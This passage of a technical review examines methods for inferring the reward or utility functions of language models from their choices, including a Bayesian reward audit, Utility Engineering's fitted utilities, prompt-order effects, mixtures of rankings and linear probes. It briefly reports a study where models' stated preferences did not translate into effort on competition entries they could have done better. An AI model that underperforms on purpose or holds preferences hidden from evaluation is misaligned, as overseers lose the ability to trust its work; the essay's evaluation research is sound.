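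Bou and colleagues avoid the copying reward by using a linear class, R(x) = θ · φ(x). The features φ(x) are the language model's internal states averaged over the text, and the observer has to infer the weights θ. The method starts from a Gaussian prior centred on zero and updates it with Bayes' rule. Since the exact posterior is hard to compute, the method approximates it with an independent Gaussian for each weight. It processes the data in five rounds, and each round's posterior becomes the next round's prior.

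The researchers repeated the audit with a reward for helpfulness. The table gives the results for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The second row is the probability that the inferred reward scores a random good text above a random bad one.

| | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
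| Good text scores above bad text | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Log-determinant of the posterior | −897 | −1,285 | −778 | −1,184 |

The inferred reward clearly captures something about toxicity. The baselines wrote toxic text for only about 12 to 26 per cent of a set of high-risk prompts, so many pairs contain no real difference and the reward probably can't rank every pair correctly. Results for the larger model are much better on toxicity but hardly better on helpfulness.

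### What a shrinking posterior measures

The last row of the table gives the log-determinant, Bou and colleagues' measure of the remaining ambiguity. For independent weights, it is the sum of the logarithms of their variances, so a lower value means a smaller volume of plausible rewards. It fell in every round, ending at −897 for the 1B model, compared with −196 for a single-round version that ranked pairs about as accurately. Bou and colleagues take this as evidence that the procedure reduces non-identifiability, and suggest that an expanding posterior would indicate conflicting data or a misspecified reward.

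However, under this model the posterior cannot expand if the fitting has converged. The new variance of weight i satisfies

1/σᵢ²(new) = 1/σᵢ²(old) + α² Σ Δφᵢ² E[P(1 − P)],

where the sum runs over the pairs of texts, Δφᵢ is the difference between their values of feature i, P is the predicted probability that the expert's text wins, and E averages over the posterior. No term in the sum is negative, whichever text the expert wrote, so every variance shrinks or stays the same. Random labels could even make the posterior shrink faster. They would keep P near one half, where P(1 − P) is 0.25, whereas confident predictions of 0.95 give only 0.05. Contraction therefore reflects how much the observer has seen and how varied it was, but not whether the data agree with the model.

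The drop from −196 to −897 also looks larger than it is. The 1B model's internal states normally have 2,048 dimensions. If each dimension is a feature, the typical standard deviation of a weight fell from 0.95 to 0.80, and the volume shrank by a factor of about 10¹⁵² only because there are so many weights. The 8B model has 4,096 dimensions, so −1,285 corresponds to a typical standard deviation of 0.85. Its posterior is thus wider for each weight than the 1B model's, despite the lower total.

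Splitting data into rounds does not add information. With exact updating, using the data in five rounds gives the same posterior as using it all at once. Any difference between the two results must come from the amount of data or from the approximation.

Approximating the posterior with independent Gaussians can also hide ambiguity. Suppose an observer infers the delivery robot's weights in the district where the toll on each route equals its safety score. The data determine only the sum of the two weights, so they fail the rank condition. If the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 1, the true posterior standard deviation of the difference between the weights stays at 1.41, however much data the observer collects. With independent Gaussians, once the data have reduced each weight's standard deviation to 0.1, the reported figure for the difference is 0.14, and the observer would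 seem to know the difference more precisely than is possible from the data.

A posterior can also narrow around a wrong answer when the class of candidates doesn't include the true utility function. The robot that avoided the toll on route D cared more about speed than safety, but the best-fitting value of β(w₁ − w₂) was −0.47, which implies the opposite. With a broad prior, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.07 after 400 choices and 0.007 after 40,000, so the observer becomes more certain of the wrong conclusion as data accumulate.

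### Diagnostics and retraining

The audit has two further checks. The first splits the uncertainty of a prediction about a text into a part that would remain if the weights were known and a part that comes from not knowing them. When the second part is large, the auditor should not trust the inferred reward on that text.

Bou and colleagues tested the warning by inserting irrelevant keywords into some prompts and trying to detect the resulting texts. A toxicity classifier scored about 0.56 to 0.58 and the variance of the inferred reward scored 0.86 to 0.88, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The variance also correlated with a text's distance from the training data, with a coefficient of 0.989.

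Much of that correlation follows from the formula. The variance of a linear reward with independent weights is Σ σᵢ²φᵢ(x)², and the researchers had standardised the features to have an average of zero, so the variance is a weighted squared distance from the average text. This makes it a sensible way to detect unusual text, but it will stay low when a text looks ordinary, even if the reward is wrong because a feature is missing.

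The second check is to train the baseline on the inferred reward and see whether it behaves like a model trained on the true reward. With the reward from the first round, the 1B model learned to write broken fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoided toxic words but made no sense. With the rewards from rounds two to five, it wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward.

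The first-round failure shows why this check is valuable. A reward can rank existing texts well and still fail in training, because training pushes the model towards high-scoring texts that may be unlike any in the data. Success is harder to interpret, because the researchers compared average reward, drift from the baseline and the share of toxic replies, and many different policies could match on all three. Suppose one reward penalises insults and another penalises swear words. If nearly all the baseline's insults contain swear words, training on either reward will reduce toxicity equally, and the two models will differ only when a prompt invites an insult without swear words. Even identical policies would not identify a single reward, because adding a constant to the reward for each prompt leaves the best policy unchanged.

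An auditor of a real system also has no true reward, so they would have to compare the retrained model with the audited one. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that linear rewards are restrictive, that poor features can hide what matters, and that a classifier and fairly small models may not represent realistic cases.

### A separate utility for every outcome

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, use a class with no features at all. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak, a US carbon tax and an asteroid hitting the Earth. Each outcome x has its own mean utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the model's choices follow

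P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The zero and unit of utility are again conventions.

Behaviour can easily refute this class despite its 1,000 parameters, because there are 124,750 pairs of outcomes and each outcome must keep the same utility whatever the alternative is. Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence by fitting the utilities to some pairs and predicting the model's preferences in others. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. The probability that preferences among three random outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1 per cent for the largest models.

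High accuracy on new pairs is good evidence of a broad ranking, but weaker evidence of preferences between closely ranked outcomes. Suppose a model sorts the 500 outcomes into ten equal tiers, always chooses the higher tier, and chooses at random within a tier. A ranking by tier would predict its choice in about 95 per cent of randomly drawn pairs, even though the model has no preferences within tiers.

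The most widely discussed results depend on small differences in utility. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N people from a given country, and concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate is exp(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b. With Δb = 0.46, the rate is 1.6 when a = 1 but 10 when a = 0.2. An extreme rate may therefore mean only that the number of people saved has little effect on the model's utility.

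The answers offered to a model also affect which preferences it appears to have. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had GPT-4o compare lives from 11 countries on rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" in every comparison. GPT-4o may still have had slight preferences and chosen the neutral answer anyway. But forced choices alone can't distinguish a preference that would affect a decision from a habit of breaking ties consistently.

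### Wording, order and more than one ranking

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed similar across languages, phrasings and option labels, and found high correlations throughout. They also presented each pair of options in both orders and averaged the answers, because models sometimes pick "A" both times. They interpret picking "A" both times as a way of expressing indifference, and averaging did improve the predictions. But when a model picks the same label both times, averaging gives an even split whether or not the model is indifferent.

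Newer results are mixed on how much option order and prompt wording affect measured preferences. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured how models' values changed after training on different mixtures of opinions, and reports that reversing the order of the options reversed the direction of the measured change in most cases. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) finds that the wording of a prompt affects how strongly models favour the first option, and that commands seem to increase the effect. However, Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, studied nine models' preferences about air travel, restaurants and products, and found that the choice of model mattered more than the wording. Both kinds of result could be right if order and wording mostly decide close comparisons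 and the model's general ranking decides the rest.

Even when the wording and order are fixed, a model's choices may not fit a single utility function. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If each option has one utility plus independent noise of the same kind, then whenever A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In nearly all cases, the models violated this condition by more than sampling error could explain.

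The result counts against the Bradley–Terry model, but less clearly against Mazeika and colleagues' model, which gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 10, 0.1 and 0.1. B then beats C almost always, but A beats C only 58 per cent of the time, which violates the condition. Even with separate variances, the model can't produce a cycle in which each option beats the next more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues report such a cycle in GPT-OSS-20B's choices of whom a runaway car should hit: an athlete over an executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

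One proposal is that a model draws on several rankings and uses one of them for each answer. If it is equally likely to use ABC, BCA or CAB, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Mixtures of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. Observed choices can still refute the proposal, because any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so no mixture can produce all three more than two thirds of the time each.

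The number of rankings is less certain. The estimates went up to 4.9, but in simulations the method became less reliable when there were five rankings. Gemma 4 31B's answers to the moral dilemmas also violated the condition, even though the estimate for them was one ranking, so a mixture of rankings can't be the whole explanation.

### Verifiability as uniqueness

Santos-Grueiro formally defines when a hypothesis about a model can be verified from the model's behaviour. Let P_θ be the distribution of observations that hypothesis θ predicts under a given set of tests. Then θ is verifiable under those tests if no other hypothesis θ' in the class has P_θ' = P_θ.

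Adding hypotheses to the class can only make verification harder, because each new one is a possible rival and the old ones remain. Suppose the class contains only rewards that ignore the prompt, with the zero fixed by convention, and enough comparisons identify one of them. If the observer then admits rewards that depend on the prompt, every candidate R has rivals of the form R + c(p), where c(p) depends only on the prompt, and no candidate can be verified.

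Most users do not need to identify a unique reward function. An observer can verify a claim about a model if all the hypotheses that fit the observations agree about that claim. For example, adding a prompt-dependent constant c(p) to a reward function R does not change how it ranks two replies to the same prompt, so an observer can verify that a model prefers the less toxic reply without finding the constants. However, no finite set of tests can distinguish models that behave alike under those tests but would behave differently elsewhere.

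The important rivals for the 500 outcomes are utility functions that depend on the kind of task. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this by asking seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate texts, as competition entries. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In 51.2 per cent of decided cases (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), judges who didn't know the promised outcome preferred the entry written for an outcome the model ranked highly. When the prompt instead stressed the importance of doing well, the judges preferred the resulting entry 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could have produced better work.

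One explanation is that the fitted utilities describe only how the models answer questions about preferences. Another is that the models have these preferences generally but didn't expect extra effort to bring about the outcome. More comparisons of the original kind can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same answers.

### Evidence from inside the model

Two hypotheses that predict the same replies may predict different activity inside the model, so internal evidence could rule one of them out. To use such evidence, the observer has to add a hypothesis about where and how the model represents utilities.

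Mazeika and colleagues assumed that an outcome's utility is a linear function of the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing a description of the outcome. They trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of these numbers, to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the separately fitted utilities did. Unlike the table of 500 fitted utilities, a probe can also assign a utility to a new outcome.

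If a probe can predict utilities from a model's hidden states, then those states contain information about the utilities, but the model may not use it to choose. Hidden states may also encode how pleasant most people would find an outcome, for example. The probe could pick up that information while the model's choice depended on something else. The probe's predictions also have the same arbitrary zero and unit as the utilities in its training data.

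Intervening on the hidden states would be a stronger test. If researchers change them so that the probe's utility estimate for an outcome rises, and the model then chooses that outcome more often, what the probe measures affects the choice. If the choices stay the same, what it measures is probably only correlated with them.

Researchers could help explain the failed incentives by applying the same probe while a model writes an essay for a promised outcome. If its signal were as strong as in direct comparisons, the preference would be present but not affecting the essay. If the signal were missing, the model might represent the preference only when asked about it. Either result would be tentative, because a probe trained on direct comparisons may not work on a different task.

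Bellot and colleagues showed that past behaviour does not determine all of an agent's beliefs. Evidence from inside a model could also reveal the remaining beliefs. In an early example, Arghal and colleagues reconstructed a model's map of a grid.

Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to robust alignment rather than to a superficial rule or to behaviour confined to certain situations. Researchers check what a feature means on a finite set of prompts, so its meaning on other prompts is also an inference. Internal evidence helps most when the feature still predicts the model's behaviour in tasks that were not used to find it.
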